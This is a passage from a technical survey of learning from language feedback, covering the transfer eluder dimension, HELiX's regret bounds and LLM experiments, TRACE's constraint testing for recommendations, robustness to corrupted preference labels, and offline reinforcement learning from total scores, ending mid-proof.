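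The left side measures how badly $\eta$ fits the feedback that each earlier action would produce if $\eta'$ were true. The term $\ell^{\min}_{\eta'}(a_i)$ is the lowest average loss that any hypothesis achieves on that feedback. Subtracting it ensures that noise affecting all hypotheses equally doesn't count as evidence against $\eta$. The dimension is again the length of the longest sequence of independent actions, and it is small when a few pieces of feedback determine the rewards.

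If two hypotheses assign different rewards to an action but the feedback never distinguishes them, the dimension is infinite, because the learner could repeat the action forever and each repetition would still be independent of the earlier ones. This happens with random text, and with the smart speaker and its two explanations of a hum.

*RetroAgent* (2026) adapts the measure to an agent that stores written lessons from past attempts. The adapted measure counts how many more policies the agent may have to evaluate before the lessons it retrieves resolve the relevant uncertainty.

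The orders of growth in the table are Xu and colleagues' bounds on the transfer eluder dimension. Two of them need correcting, because the definition allows a different pair of hypotheses for each action in the sequence. When the teacher names the first wrong step, the dimension is at least 1,000, far above the stated order of 40, because each of the thousand attempts that end in 0 is independent of the others. For example, the hypotheses 5‑2‑8‑0 and 5‑2‑8‑1 give the attempt 5‑2‑8‑0 different rewards. Every other attempt that ends in 0 has its first mistake in the first three digits, at the same place under both hypotheses, so the feedback on it is the same under both. The same argument works when the teacher also gives the correction.

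The proof in the paper avoids this by fixing one hypothesis of each pair as the true one. Foster and Rakhlin make the same restriction by defining the ordinary eluder dimension relative to the true reward function. With this restriction, and a verifier that returns 0 for consistent and 1 for inconsistent, the dimensions for the four kinds of feedback equal the worst-case failures in the table, which are 9,999, 36, 4 and 1. The regret bound for HELiX still holds with this correction, because its proof only compares hypotheses with the true one.

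### Feedback that contains the reward

A learner with rich feedback should never be worse off than one that sees only the reward, provided that the feedback contains the reward in some form. Xu and colleagues call such feedback *discriminative*, or *reward-informative* in the 2025 version. It means that whenever two hypotheses give an action different rewards, the verifier can tell them apart from the feedback on that action. Formally, there is a constant $C_F > 0$ such that, for every action $a$ and all hypotheses $\eta$ and $\eta'$,

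$$|r_\eta(a)-r_{\eta'}(a)|^2 \;\le\; C_F\,\Big(\mathbb{E}_{o\sim f_\eta(a)}\big[\ell(a,o,\eta')\big]-\ell^{\min}_\eta(a)\Big)$$

All four kinds of feedback in the puzzle satisfy this condition. A review that ends with a star rating also satisfies it if the average rating is the reward. Feedback from a teacher who comments only on handwriting does not, because hypotheses that differ about the answer can still match on the handwriting.

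For discriminative feedback, the transfer eluder dimension is at most the ordinary eluder dimension, once the verifier's loss has been multiplied by $C_F$. If an action is independent of its predecessors in the transfer sense, two hypotheses disagree about its reward even though the feedback on the earlier actions hardly separates them. By the inequality above, these hypotheses must also have similar rewards on the earlier actions, so the action is independent in the ordinary sense too. Every sequence that counts towards the transfer dimension therefore also counts towards the ordinary one.

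If a critique barely hints at the reward, the constant $C_F$ is large, and the learner needs many such critiques to learn what it could have learned from one exact score. "Never harder" therefore means only that discriminative feedback leaves no more independent actions to try than reward feedback does.

### How HELiX works

HELiX stands for Hypothesis Elimination using Language-informed Exploration. It takes its first action at random and then repeats the following steps.

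1. It receives the feedback on its last action and updates the set $\mathcal{H}_t$ of surviving hypotheses. A hypothesis survives if its average loss so far, $m_t(\eta)$, is within a margin $\epsilon_t$ of the lowest average loss of any hypothesis, $m_t^{\min}$:

$$\mathcal{H}_t = \big\{\eta\in\mathcal{H}_{t-1} : m_t(\eta)-m_t^{\min}\le\epsilon_t\big\}$$

2. It looks for a consensus. For each policy $\pi$, it calculates the most that the policy could lose under any surviving hypothesis, compared with the best policy $\pi_\eta$ under that hypothesis, and takes the policy for which this is smallest:

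$$\min_{\pi}\max_{\eta\in\mathcal{H}_t}\big[r_\eta(\pi_\eta)-r_\eta(\pi)\big]$$

3. If the result is zero, the policy is optimal under every surviving hypothesis, and HELiX follows it.
4. Otherwise, HELiX explores. It finds the surviving hypothesis under which the highest reward is possible and takes the action that would earn it.

Suppose the solution to the puzzle is 3‑1‑7‑4 and the teacher names the first wrong step. HELiX begins with 10,000 hypotheses. It submits 3‑8‑2‑0 and the teacher names the second step, so the first digit must be 3 and the second can't be 8. That leaves 900 hypotheses. It then submits 3‑1‑5‑4, the teacher names the third step, and 90 remain. After it submits 3‑1‑7‑0 and the teacher names the fourth step, nine remain. With the reward alone, HELiX would still have 9,997 hypotheses after the same three failures.

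The rule in step 4 is known as *optimism*. It makes no difference in this puzzle, because the best possible reward is 1 under every hypothesis, but it matters when some actions are safe and others uncertain. Suppose a diner knows that an old restaurant is worth 0.6, while a new one is worth 0.9 under one hypothesis and 0.1 under another. The diner can't learn which hypothesis is right by eating at the old restaurant. A diner who adopted the pessimistic hypothesis would keep going back there, and would lose 0.3 every evening if the new restaurant is in fact worth 0.9. A diner who follows the optimistic rule tries the new restaurant and learns from the feedback which hypothesis is right.

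Xu and colleagues point out that asking a language model for its single best action is like picking one hypothesis that fits the history and acting on it. They conjecture that this method has no regret guarantee in general, since such greedy learners can fail even when they observe their rewards.

The consensus check handles feedback that identifies the best action but not the rewards. For example, a navigation app might always reply "the coastal road is the best" without giving any travel times. This reply is consistent with a hypothesis under which the mountain road is equally good, so an optimistic driver might take the mountain road every day. But the coastal road is optimal under every remaining hypothesis, so HELiX takes it from the second round on. Once there is a consensus, it persists because the set of hypotheses only shrinks.

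### The regret bound and its proof

Under the three assumptions, the regret of HELiX over $T$ rounds satisfies

$$\text{Regret}(T)\le\widetilde{O}\Big(T^{3/4}\,\big(\log N\big)^{1/4}\,\sqrt{\dim_{TE}}\Big)$$

The symbol $\widetilde{O}$ hides constants and logarithmic factors in $T$, and $\dim_{TE}$ is the transfer eluder dimension at a very fine scale. The *covering number* $N$ is the number of hypotheses needed to represent all the others closely, where two hypotheses are close if the verifier always gives them similar losses. Hypotheses that differ only in wording therefore count as one, and for a finite set, $N$ is at most the number of hypotheses.

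Because $T^{3/4}$ grows more slowly than $T$, HELiX is a no-regret algorithm whenever the dimension is finite. The number of hypotheses matters little because only the fourth root of its logarithm appears in the regret bound, a factor of 1.74 for the puzzle's 10,000 hypotheses. The dimension matters more, and it is largely independent of the number of hypotheses. *The Tilted Sampling Problem* (2026) draws the same distinction for learners that see their rewards. In that setting, the size of a finite class determines how much evidence learners need to rule out wrong functions, while the eluder dimension depends on the structure of the problem.

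The proof has four parts. First, the margin for survival has to be wide enough that noise is unlikely to eliminate the true hypothesis. Let $\beta_T$ be this margin, measured in total loss over $T$ rounds rather than average loss.

HELiX takes the action with the highest reward under any surviving hypothesis. If the true hypothesis has survived, that reward is at least the true reward of the best action. The regret in that round is then at most the *width* of the surviving set at the chosen action, which is the largest difference between the action's true reward and its reward under any surviving hypothesis.

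The third part shows that large disagreements are rare. Suppose the width exceeds $\epsilon$ in some round, so that a surviving hypothesis is wrong by more than $\epsilon$ about the chosen action. If that action depends on some group of earlier actions, the feedback on the group must have raised the hypothesis's expected loss by more than $\epsilon^2$ above the true one's. A surviving hypothesis can have accumulated only about $3\beta_T$ of such excess loss, so there can be at most $3\beta_T/\epsilon^2$ separate groups of this kind. In a long enough list of actions, however, some action must depend on many separate groups, because a group can grow without such dependence only until its length reaches the dimension. Together, these facts limit the number of rounds with a width above $\epsilon$ to

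$$\Big(\frac{3\beta_T}{\epsilon^2}+1\Big)\dim_{TE}$$

Finally, adding up the widths over all rounds gives a regret of order $\sqrt{\dim_{TE}\,\beta_T\,T}$. If we assume only that the verifier's loss is between 0 and 1, its total over $T$ rounds fluctuates randomly by an amount of order $\sqrt{T}$. The margin $\beta_T$ must then be about $\sqrt{T\log N}$, which gives the regret a factor of $T^{3/4}$.

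With a better-behaved loss, the margin can stay almost constant and the regret falls to order $\sqrt{T}$, as in an ordinary bandit. Xu and colleagues prove this for a squared loss. They suppose that the learner knows a function $g(a,o)$ that converts each piece of feedback into a number whose average is the reward, and that the verifier returns the squared difference between this number and the reward under the hypothesis. The bound becomes

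$$\text{Regret}(T)\le\widetilde{O}\Big(\sqrt{T\,\log N\,\dim_{TE}}\Big)$$

provided that the noise in $g$ rarely takes extreme values. This is a restrictive condition, since a learner with such a function could convert the text into a noisy reward and run a standard bandit algorithm. The faster rate covers a review that contains a star rating, but a critique that only describes what went wrong may have just the $T^{3/4}$ bound.

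The general bound is also very loose for simple problems. In the puzzle with first-mistake feedback, the dimension is 36. Ignoring constants, the bound on regret is smaller than $T$ only after about 12,000 rounds. A learner can't lose more than 1 per round, so the bound is uninformative before then. HELiX would fail at most 36 times. The difference is due to the bound's allowance for noise. If feedback is exact, the margin $\beta_T$ can be zero, and the formula for the number of bad rounds reduces to the dimension. The theorem is therefore more useful as evidence that regret eventually becomes small than as a forecast of how many attempts a task will take.

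### HELiX with a language model

No computer can check every possible description of an environment, so Xu and colleagues replaced the full set of hypotheses with a few that a language model proposes. Their program works as follows:

1. The model reads the history of actions and feedback and writes several short hypotheses in one reply, each with an action that suits it. The experiments used three.
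2. A further prompt asks the model to score every action under every hypothesis from 0 to 1, which gives a three-by-three table.
3. If one action has the top score under all three hypotheses, the program takes it. This replaces the consensus check.
4. Otherwise, it takes the action with the highest score in the table. If there is a tie, it prefers the hypothesis and action that the model wrote first.

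One variant breaks ties by also asking for some random actions and subtracting their average score under each hypothesis. Every action scores about the same under a vague hypothesis such as "fire anywhere", so that hypothesis has little influence after the subtraction.

Unlike the theory, the program has no separate verifier, so it relies on the model to propose only hypotheses that fit the history. Its scores also aren't quite estimated rewards. In the Battleship prompt, the model rates whether each shot is "aligned with the hypothesis". In one example in the paper, the hypothesis suggests firing at square A5, and the model scores A5 at 1.0, E5 at 0.3 and E2 at 0.1. A poor shot could also score 1.0 if the hypothesis recommended it. Since each action is written to suit its own hypothesis, scores near the maximum are common, and much may depend on how the program breaks ties.

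Xu and colleagues tested the program on two games with Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, an Anthropic model from October 2024. In Battleship, the model had 20 turns to find and sink three ships on a grid. After each turn, it learned whether it had hit or missed and saw the map so far. In Minesweeper, it had 20 turns to uncover all the safe squares without hitting a mine. The researchers scored the games with a reward the model never saw, which included half a point for hitting a ship without sinking it and 0.2 for uncovering a safe square.

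In both Battleship and Minesweeper, HELiX collected more reward than the same model proposing one hypothesis and one action per turn. The variant with random reference actions did best. The 2025 version of the paper also included Wordle, with 50 secret five-letter words, ten guesses, and feedback that identified only the first wrong letter. This is the closest test of the four-step example. HELiX also did better there, but by a smaller margin than in the other two games, where gathering information matters more. If any string of letters could be the answer, a player could fail 125 times before succeeding, so ten guesses are enough only for a player that knows which strings are English words.

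HELiX used about four times as many tokens as the single-hypothesis baseline (2.8 million versus 0.7 million in Battleship, and 2.1 million versus 0.55 million in Minesweeper), so part of its advantage could come from the extra computation. But computation doesn't explain all of the advantage, because a version without the consensus check used even more tokens, about 4.5 times the baseline, and collected less reward than the full program.

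The theorem also doesn't cover the games, because it assumes that the best action is the same in every round. A player who has just sunk a ship shouldn't fire at the same square again. Xu and colleagues extend the theory to situations that change from round to round, but only when the changes don't depend on the learner's actions. The experiments support the general idea of keeping several hypotheses and exploring when they disagree. They don't test the rate $T^{3/4}$ or the role of the dimension, and they don't show how much the method would help the far stronger models of 2026.

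### What the dimension and the assumptions leave out

A finite transfer eluder dimension is sufficient for learning but not necessary. When the navigation app always names the best road, its replies give no information about how good the other roads are, so hypotheses that disagree about the mountain road are never ruled out, and the dimension is infinite. HELiX still loses at most 1 in total, on its first random choice. In the four-step puzzle, showing the whole solution gives a dimension of 1 only because the puzzle has a single correct answer and every other attempt earns 0, so knowing the best action means knowing all the rewards.

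Xu and colleagues raise this objection themselves and reply that the dimension is based on the worst case for how a learner interprets feedback, whereas language models tend to accept an answer they are given and act on it. They add that the consensus check builds this behaviour into HELiX. This explains why the algorithm works on such tasks, but the theory still lacks a measure of how hard they are. A better measure would also give a lower bound on regret. They suggest adapting the decision-estimation coefficient, which weighs the immediate regret of an action against the information it provides, but language models can't directly carry out the existing algorithm based on it.

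The ordinary eluder dimension can be misleading in the same direction. Foster and Rakhlin note that it is exponentially large even when the reward function is a single unit of a neural network, although a different algorithm can learn that class efficiently. A large dimension may reflect a limitation of optimistic algorithms more than the difficulty of the problem. This issue doesn't affect the exponential saving in the four-step puzzle, because one can count the failures directly.

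Another objection is that real verifiers make mistakes. Xu and colleagues reply that the guarantee weakens gradually. If the true hypothesis's average loss can exceed the minimum by up to $\Delta$, the bound gains a term of order $\sqrt{\Delta}$ per round. Ignoring constants, even a $\Delta$ of 0.01 adds about 0.1 per round. If the learner's estimates of reward under each hypothesis are off by up to $\delta$, the bound gains a term of order $\delta$ per round. These terms don't shrink over time, so the learner no longer has a no-regret guarantee. Verifier errors can be large with language models. In *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (Li, Jiang and Li, 2026), success on a film-recommendation task fell from 57 to 21 per cent when a language model replaced a rule-based check of feedback.

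The theory also requires the true hypothesis to be among those the learner considers, and a language model that proposes three guesses per turn may leave it out. In one Battleship transcript in the paper, the model reasons about a two-cell ship, although the game's ships have five, four and three cells. Xu and colleagues checked ten Battleship games by hand and found the true hypothesis among the model's proposals in 96 per cent of steps. A complete hypothesis would give the position of every ship, which three short guesses could rarely do early in a game. The check must therefore have used a looser standard, which makes the figure hard to interpret. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence on whether language models can propose plausible hypotheses from a history is mixed, and that some models may need further training to do it.

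Finally, the feedback must come from a fixed rule. A teacher who becomes stricter as the learner improves, or who changes their mind, doesn't fit any single hypothesis that HELiX tests. Xu and colleagues sketch a more general version that allows any feedback, even from an adversary, but they leave its guarantees to future work.

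## Feedback that is incomplete, misread or wrong

HELiX eliminates hypotheses that fit the feedback badly, so a learner that misreads a critique can eliminate the right answer. Suppose a user rejects an action film from 1994 by saying "I wanted a comedy". The user hasn't said whether the decade was right. A learner that treats the reply as an objection to everything about the film may rule out the 1990s, including the comedy the user would have liked. Li and colleagues designed TRACE (Test-and-Refine Algorithm for Constraint Exploration) for such cases. It uses partial feedback to decide what to try next, but checks its interpretation of that feedback before relying on it.

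### Contradicting a constraint and naming one

TRACE treats what the user wants as a set of hidden constraints, such as "comedy" and "from the 1990s". Every possible recommendation has a latent reward, a utility between 0 and 1 that TRACE never observes. Li and colleagues assume only that the best recommendations satisfy all the constraints, so a film that breaks one may still have some utility, and films that satisfy them all may differ in utility.

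Suppose TRACE is testing the constraint "from the 1980s". The reply "I wanted something from the 90s" contradicts this constraint (*falsification*) and also names one that TRACE was missing (*identification*). The reply "I wanted a comedy" names a missing constraint but is not evidence against "from the 1980s", so TRACE should store the new constraint and continue the test.

A detector decides whether a reply contradicts the constraints under test, and a separate extractor returns the name of a violated constraint, or nothing if it can't find one. TRACE-F uses only the detector, while TRACE-I uses both.

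### Testing a constraint before accepting it

The algorithm repeats the following steps:

1. It picks a candidate constraint. TRACE-I takes one that earlier feedback named, if any are left, and otherwise picks at random. TRACE-F always picks at random.
2. It adds the candidate to the constraints it has already accepted. If no film satisfies them all, it drops the candidate without a test.
3. Otherwise, it recommends films that satisfy them all, for up to $m$ rounds, and the extractor stores any names it finds in the replies.
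4. At the first contradiction, TRACE rejects the candidate. If $m$ rounds pass without one, it accepts the candidate permanently.

When TRACE runs out of candidates or rounds, it returns a film that satisfies every accepted constraint.

In one run, the simulated user wanted sports TV shows from the 1980s. TRACE-I first tested "film". The user objected that the recommendations were not all TV shows, not all about sport and not all from the 80s, so TRACE rejected "film" after one round. It then tested "TV show". The user kept complaining about the genre and the decade, but neither complaint contradicted "TV show", and TRACE accepted it after 15 rounds. "1980s" and "sport" took another 15 rounds each, for a total of 46. The replies carried the same information throughout each test, so one round per test would have been enough here, and the other 42 rounds served to guard against misreading the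 replies.

### Guarantees with and without names

Let $H$ be the number of candidate constraints and $K$ the number that the user really has. Call a candidate bad if it rules out every best film, and let $q$ be the smallest probability that one round exposes a bad candidate. A bad candidate survives $m$ rounds with probability at most $e^{-qm}$. Li and colleagues assume that every bad candidate lowers the best available utility by more than a margin $\epsilon$, and let $q$ shrink with $\epsilon$ because users may complain less about small losses.

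With high probability, TRACE accepts all the true constraints within a number of rounds of order

$$\frac{H}{q}\ \text{ for TRACE-F}, \qquad \frac{K}{p\,q}\ \text{ for TRACE-I},$$

up to logarithmic factors. Here $p$ is the smallest probability that the extractor finds the name of a missing constraint when a reply contradicts the candidate.

With $H = 500$, $K = 5$ and $p = 0.5$, the main factors are 500 without names and 10 with them, so names appear to make the search fifty times shorter. The explicit constants in the theorems reduce this advantage to a budget of 2,650 tests without names and 1,201 with them for 95 per cent confidence, because the second bound contains a factor of 64. With fewer than about 227 candidates, TRACE-I, which uses names, has the larger budget.

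A direct count gives a better idea of the benefit. Suppose the 500 candidates are the 100 possible values of each of five attributes, every combination exists, and the detector makes no mistakes. Random search needs about 356 tests on average to find all five true values. With names, TRACE tests about two wrong values before it learns each true one, which it then tests, so it needs about 15 tests in all.

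Both theorems concern *coverage*, meaning that anything TRACE could now return satisfies all the user's constraints. If coverage fails with probability at most $\delta$, the expected simple regret of the final recommendation is at most $\delta$ plus the range of utilities among films that satisfy every constraint. For example, if those utilities run from 0.7 to 1 and $\delta$ is 0.05, the bound is 0.35. The theorems don't bound cumulative regret.

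### Errors that the theorems exclude

The guarantees still hold if the detector misses a contradiction or the extractor misses a name, though the search takes longer. But they require that the detector never report a false contradiction. If it did so in 2 per cent of rounds, a true constraint would pass a 15-round test only 74 per cent of the time. If the constraint failed, TRACE wouldn't test it again until it had accepted a different one.

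TRACE also requires users to object to bad constraints at least some of the time. If a user only mentions what is missing, as in "I wanted a comedy", TRACE can accept the wrong decade because the user never contradicts it.

The theorem for TRACE-I also requires that the extractor never return a false name and that the candidates include no harmless distractors. These are constraints that the user doesn't have but that some of the best films satisfy, such as "under two hours" when several of the best films are short. TRACE-I could accept many such constraints without making progress. Together, the assumptions require every wrong candidate to be incompatible with what the user wants, as "1980s" is with "1990s".

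A false name is less damaging than a false alarm. As long as the detector is reliable, TRACE tests the false constraint and very probably rejects it if it is bad. The learner loses rounds and the $K/p$ rate no longer holds, but the constraints it accepts still allow a best film.

### Film recommendations with lost, corrupted and misread replies

Li and colleagues tested TRACE on RecMovie, a task with 36 candidate constraints in which the program recommends a list of three titles each round and a simulated user replies in template sentences. Across 100 simulated users, TRACE-I succeeded with 73 per cent when limited to 20 lists and 86 per cent when limited to 60. The best prompting method, given the same decoded feedback, succeeded with 42 and 48 per cent.

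Part of this gap comes from how the methods choose titles. The prompting methods relied on Qwen3-4B, a small language model, while TRACE made no language-model calls in this test. Even a perfect judge choosing from 60 independent Qwen3-4B lists would have found an acceptable one for only 21 per cent of users. A fairer comparison is with a program that uses the same decoder as TRACE but accepts every named constraint at once. That program succeeded with 23 per cent of users, against 90 per cent for TRACE-I with its default 15-round tests and no common cap.

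The researchers then replaced some of the extracted names with wrong values of the same attribute, for example "1970s" for "1980s":

| Names replaced | TRACE-I | Accepting names at once |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | 90% | 23% |
| 20% | 74% | 16% |
| 50% | 60% | 8% |

The detector stayed accurate in this experiment, so the experiment tests the kind of error that TRACE can tolerate. Lost feedback did even less harm. When the researchers deleted 70 per cent of replies, the share of users who saw at least one acceptable list fell only from 95 to 87 per cent. This makes sense because a user who objects to a bad constraint in every round has only about a 0.5 per cent chance of having all 15 objections deleted.

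Replacing the rule-based detector with Qwen3-4B did much more harm, cutting the success rate of TRACE-F's final recommendation from 51 to 12 per cent, and to 8 per cent when the model reasoned before answering. The prompt may have contributed. In RecMovie, "the recommendations are not from the 80s" means that the user wants films from the 80s. The researchers explained this convention in the prompt for extracting names, but not in the prompt for the detector. As an extractor, the same model raised the share of users who saw an acceptable list from 57 to 74 per cent.

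A separate experiment used the code-guessing game Mastermind to test the value of names as the number of candidates grew from 9 to 60. TRACE-F's average number of tests rose from 9 to 51, and its success rate fell from 100 to 74 per cent. TRACE-I succeeded in at least 99 per cent of games. Its average number of tests also rose, from 4 to 18, even though its bound doesn't contain $H$. This is probably because, with more colours to choose from, a wrong guess reveals a correct colour less often, which lowers $p$.

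Knowing the constraints doesn't guarantee a good result either. In a travel-planning task, TRACE with Qwen3-4B accepted all the true constraints in 84 per cent of cases, but the final plans passed every check in 16 per cent. With the stronger DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the figures were 86 and 90 per cent.

Language models can also respond badly to accurate feedback. In *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), six small models became more likely to repeat a failed tool call once the transcript contained the call and its error message. They reproduced the call exactly on 19 per cent of items, compared with none before the failure. Most of the effect came from the models copying the call's text, not from the error message. TRACE avoids this kind of loop by keeping a list of the candidates it has rejected.

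### Comments that help or mislead

TRACE treats a comment as a proposal to test. A comment can instead make the learner favour some options without ruling out the others. *CUPID in the Model Zoo* (Nguyen, Liu and Senanayake, 2026) takes this approach to help a user choose one language model from many. In each round, the user compares answers from two models and may add a comment such as "I need a cheap model". Another language model decides which candidates fit the comment, and CUPID adds a bonus to their scores. As in HELiX, the scores are optimistic.

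Let $w_t$ be the width of the range of plausible utilities for the top-scoring model, and let $\kappa_t$ be the bonus of the truly best model minus the largest bonus of any other. The loss in round $t$ then satisfies

$$r_t \le \max(w_t - \kappa_t,\ 0) + 2\nu_t$$

where $\nu_t$ is the error from not yet knowing which qualities the user cares about. If $w_t$ is 0.4 and $\nu_t$ is zero, a helpful comment with $\kappa_t = 0.1$ lowers the bound to 0.3, and a misleading one with $\kappa_t = -0.1$ raises it to 0.5.

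$\kappa_t$ is positive only if the best model gets a larger bonus than every other model. CUPID gives the same bonus to every model that fits the feedback, so a comment like "cheap" improves the bound only if it singles out the best model. If several models fit, including the best, $\kappa_t$ is zero. If the best model doesn't fit but another does, $\kappa_t$ is negative.

Nguyen and colleagues limit the bonus in each round by tying it to the spread of the current scores, but they don't limit the number of misleading comments. A hundred misleading comments at 0.1 each add 10 to the bound on total regret. If every comment misleads by that much, the bound grows linearly with the number of rounds.

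In simulations, useful comments reduced the average number of rounds CUPID needed to settle on a suitable model from 4.2 to 2.2 in one set-up and made no difference in another. The researchers also tested CUPID with adversarial, repetitive and gibberish comments, when it still had the user's comparisons to guide it. The models it chose scored an average of 79.1 out of 100 on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 71.8 for a simple method that sometimes explores at random and 58.7 for one based on a public leaderboard's ranking method.

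### Preference labels from imperfect judges

The comparisons can also be wrong. Di, He and Gu (2024), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, study a learner that picks two actions and is told which is better, while an adversary may reverse up to $C$ of the answers. If $d$ numbers describe each action, the regret over $T$ rounds is of order $d\sqrt{T} + dC$, leaving out a factor for how sharply preferences respond to differences in reward. With $d = 5$, $T = 10{,}000$ and 100 reversed answers, this expression equals 1,000. An early bound for ordinary bandits, from 2018, multiplied $C$ by $\sqrt{T}$, which would give at least 10,000 here. Di and colleagues' learner avoids this multiplication by giving less weight to comparisons it is very uncertain about, where a false answer could do the most damage.

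Human judges are more likely to be biased in one direction than to reverse their answers outright. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) considers $M$ sources of preferences, such as annotators or reward models. In each episode, every source compares the learner's trajectory with one from a fixed reference policy. A source's probability of preferring the learner's trajectory may differ from an ideal judge's, but the paper assumes that these differences add up to at most $\omega$ for each source over all $T$ episodes. Regret here is the loss in the probability that the ideal judge prefers the learner's trajectory to the reference.

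If the learner knows how its actions change the environment, its regret is of order $\sqrt{T/M} + \omega$. Ignoring constants, logarithms and a factor for the number of features, 10,000 episodes give the following values:

| Total error $\omega$ | Average error per episode | 1 source | 4 sources | 100 sources |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 50 | 10 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 150 | 100 | 60 |
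| 500 | 0.05 | 600 | 550 | 510 |

Averaging feedback from more sources reduces random noise but not a bias that the sources share. A constant bias of five percentage points makes $\omega$ equal to $0.05T$. Because this grows linearly with $T$, the learner loses its no-regret guarantee, as HELiX does when its verifier has a constant error.

No algorithm can avoid the dependence on $\omega$. Suppose there are two actions, and the ideal judge prefers the better one to the reference 55 per cent of the time and the other 50 per cent of the time. If every source answers by tossing a fair coin, each source's total error over 10,000 episodes is at most 500, but the learner can't tell which action is better. Averaged over the two possibilities, it picks the wrong action half the time and loses 250 in total.

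A learner that pools all the labels and treats them as unbiased can do far worse. Shi and colleagues construct a case in which its regret is of order $\omega\sqrt{T}$, or 5,000 for $\omega = 50$. Because the learner allows only for random noise, its set of plausible explanations may exclude the true one. Choosing optimistically from that set then leads it to repeat the same mistake. Their algorithm instead gives less weight to unreliable comparisons.

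When the learner must also discover how its actions change the environment, the bound gains another term of order $\sqrt{T}$. This term doesn't shrink as $M$ grows, because more judges add opinions about the learner's trajectory but no new trajectories.

The algorithm also needs an upper limit on $\omega$ to be set in advance. If the true value is higher, the only guarantee is that regret can't exceed $T$. Shi and colleagues suggest a limit of $\sqrt{T/M}$, which keeps regret at that order as long as $\omega$ doesn't exceed the limit. For four sources and 10,000 episodes, the limit is 50, so each source's preference probabilities may be off by an average of only half a percentage point.

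## When a total score is as good as a score for each step

A learner that sees only totals can often work out what each step was worth. Suppose each correct digit in the four-step puzzle earns a quarter of a point, and the learner has a file of random attempts with their totals. Attempts that begin with the correct digit average 0.325 points and the others average 0.075, so the learner can find the first digit by comparing averages. The same comparison works for the other three positions.

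Jia and colleagues prove a general version of this for *offline* reinforcement learning, which uses only a fixed dataset. Their argument has four parts:

1. Even a learner that sees every step's reward needs data that cover the states and actions of other policies. To get within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy in the worst case, it needs at least order $C/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories, where $C$ is large when coverage is poor.
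2. From totals alone, a learner can fit step rewards whose sums are accurate on the data.
3. These sums remain accurate on average for other policies, with a loss of accuracy that depends on the same $C$.
4. The learner can therefore fill in the fitted rewards and run an algorithm designed for step rewards. The extra data it needs grow only polynomially with the horizon $H$.

The third part is surprising because there are two ways to measure coverage, and the more obvious one for total scores is far worse.

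### Two kinds of coverage

*State-action coverage* compares how often a new policy $\pi$ and the data-collecting policy $\pi_{\text{off}}$ take each action in each state:

$$C_{\text{sa}} = \max_{h,\,s,\,a} \frac{d_h^{\pi}(s,a)}{d_h^{\pi_{\text{off}}}(s,a)}$$

Here $d_h^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the probability that $\pi$ reaches state $s$ at step $h$ and takes action $a$. *Trajectory coverage* makes the same comparison for complete attempts:

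$$C_{\text{traj}} = \max_{\tau} \frac{d^{\pi}(\tau)}{d^{\pi_{\text{off}}}(\tau)}$$

Higher values of $C_{\text{sa}}$ and $C_{\text{traj}}$ mean worse coverage. If the state in the puzzle is just the current position, a random attempt has the right digit at each position with probability 0.1, so $C_{\text{sa}}$ is 10 for the policy that always submits the solution. A random attempt matches the complete solution with probability 1 in 10,000, so $C_{\text{traj}}$ is 10,000. With ten steps, $C_{\text{sa}}$ is still 10, but $C_{\text{traj}}$ is ten billion.

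$C_{\text{sa}}$ is at most $C_{\text{traj}}$, because the probability of a state-action pair is the sum of the probabilities of all the trajectories that pass through it. Step rewards let a learner check its estimates one pair at a time, so $C_{\text{sa}}$ is the natural measure. A learner that sees only total rewards can check only whole trajectories, which seems to require $C_{\text{traj}}$.

### Filling in the missing rewards

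The method of Jia and colleagues is simple:

1. Split the dataset into two halves.
2. On the first half, choose the reward function from a set $\mathcal{R}$ of candidates whose sums best match the totals $R$:

$$\hat r = \arg\min_{r\in\mathcal{R}} \sum_{(\tau,R)} \Big(\sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s_h,a_h) - R\Big)^2$$

3. Label every step in the second half with its fitted reward.
4. Run any offline algorithm that accepts step rewards.

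Theorem 1 of the paper assumes that one policy generated $n$ independent trajectories, that totals lie between 0 and 1, and that $\mathcal{R}$ contains the true reward function. Let $J(\pi)$ be the true average return of a policy and $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ its average return under the fitted rewards. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy satisfies

$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi)-J(\pi)| \;\lesssim\; H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{sa}}\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

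where $\lesssim$ leaves out a constant. The final policy then falls short of the best one by at most the offline algorithm's own error plus a term of this form.

In that last bound, $C_{\text{sa}}$ has to account for every policy the algorithm might return, since the algorithm may choose a policy because the fitted rewards overestimate its value. *Pessimistic* algorithms evaluate each policy using the least favourable rewards that still fit the data, so they only need the data to cover the best policy.

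### Why errors that cancel in the data also cancel elsewhere

Fitted step rewards can be wrong even when their sums are right. Suppose a traveller takes a train or a bus to a town, and then a ferry or a plane to an island. The learner has ratings for three routes: 0.5 for train and ferry, 0.7 for train and plane, and 0.4 for bus and ferry. If each route's rating is the sum of the rewards for its two legs, the unrated route, bus and plane, must be worth 0.4 + 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.6.

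The learner may still divide the totals wrongly, for example by giving both first legs 0.2 too much and both second legs 0.2 too little. These errors cancel on the three rated routes, and they also cancel on the fourth. If $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the errors on the two legs, then

$$e_1(\text{bus})+e_2(\text{plane}) = \big[e_1(\text{bus})+e_2(\text{ferry})\big]+\big[e_1(\text{train})+e_2(\text{plane})\big]-\big[e_1(\text{train})+e_2(\text{ferry})\big]$$

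and all three brackets on the right are zero. The errors therefore cancel for every policy, however it mixes the routes. This works because all four routes pass through the same town, and the reward for the second leg doesn't depend on how the traveller got there.

The *change of trajectory measure lemma* extends this to longer attempts and to errors that only nearly cancel. If $f(\tau)$ is the total error of the fitted rewards along a trajectory, then

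$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[f(\tau)^2\big]\;\lesssim\; H^3\,C_{\text{sa}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{off}}}\big[f(\tau)^2\big]$$

The proof rests on two ideas. The first is that if the total scores are accurate, the errors before a state that is common in the data must nearly always add up to about the same number. Suppose they added up to +0.3 on some attempts and −0.3 on others. By the Markov property, what follows the state doesn't depend on how the attempt reached it, so the later errors have the same distribution in both cases. They can't cancel both +0.3 and −0.3, so many totals would be wrong. If the errors before the state nearly always add up to about 0.2, the errors after it must nearly always add up to about −0.2.

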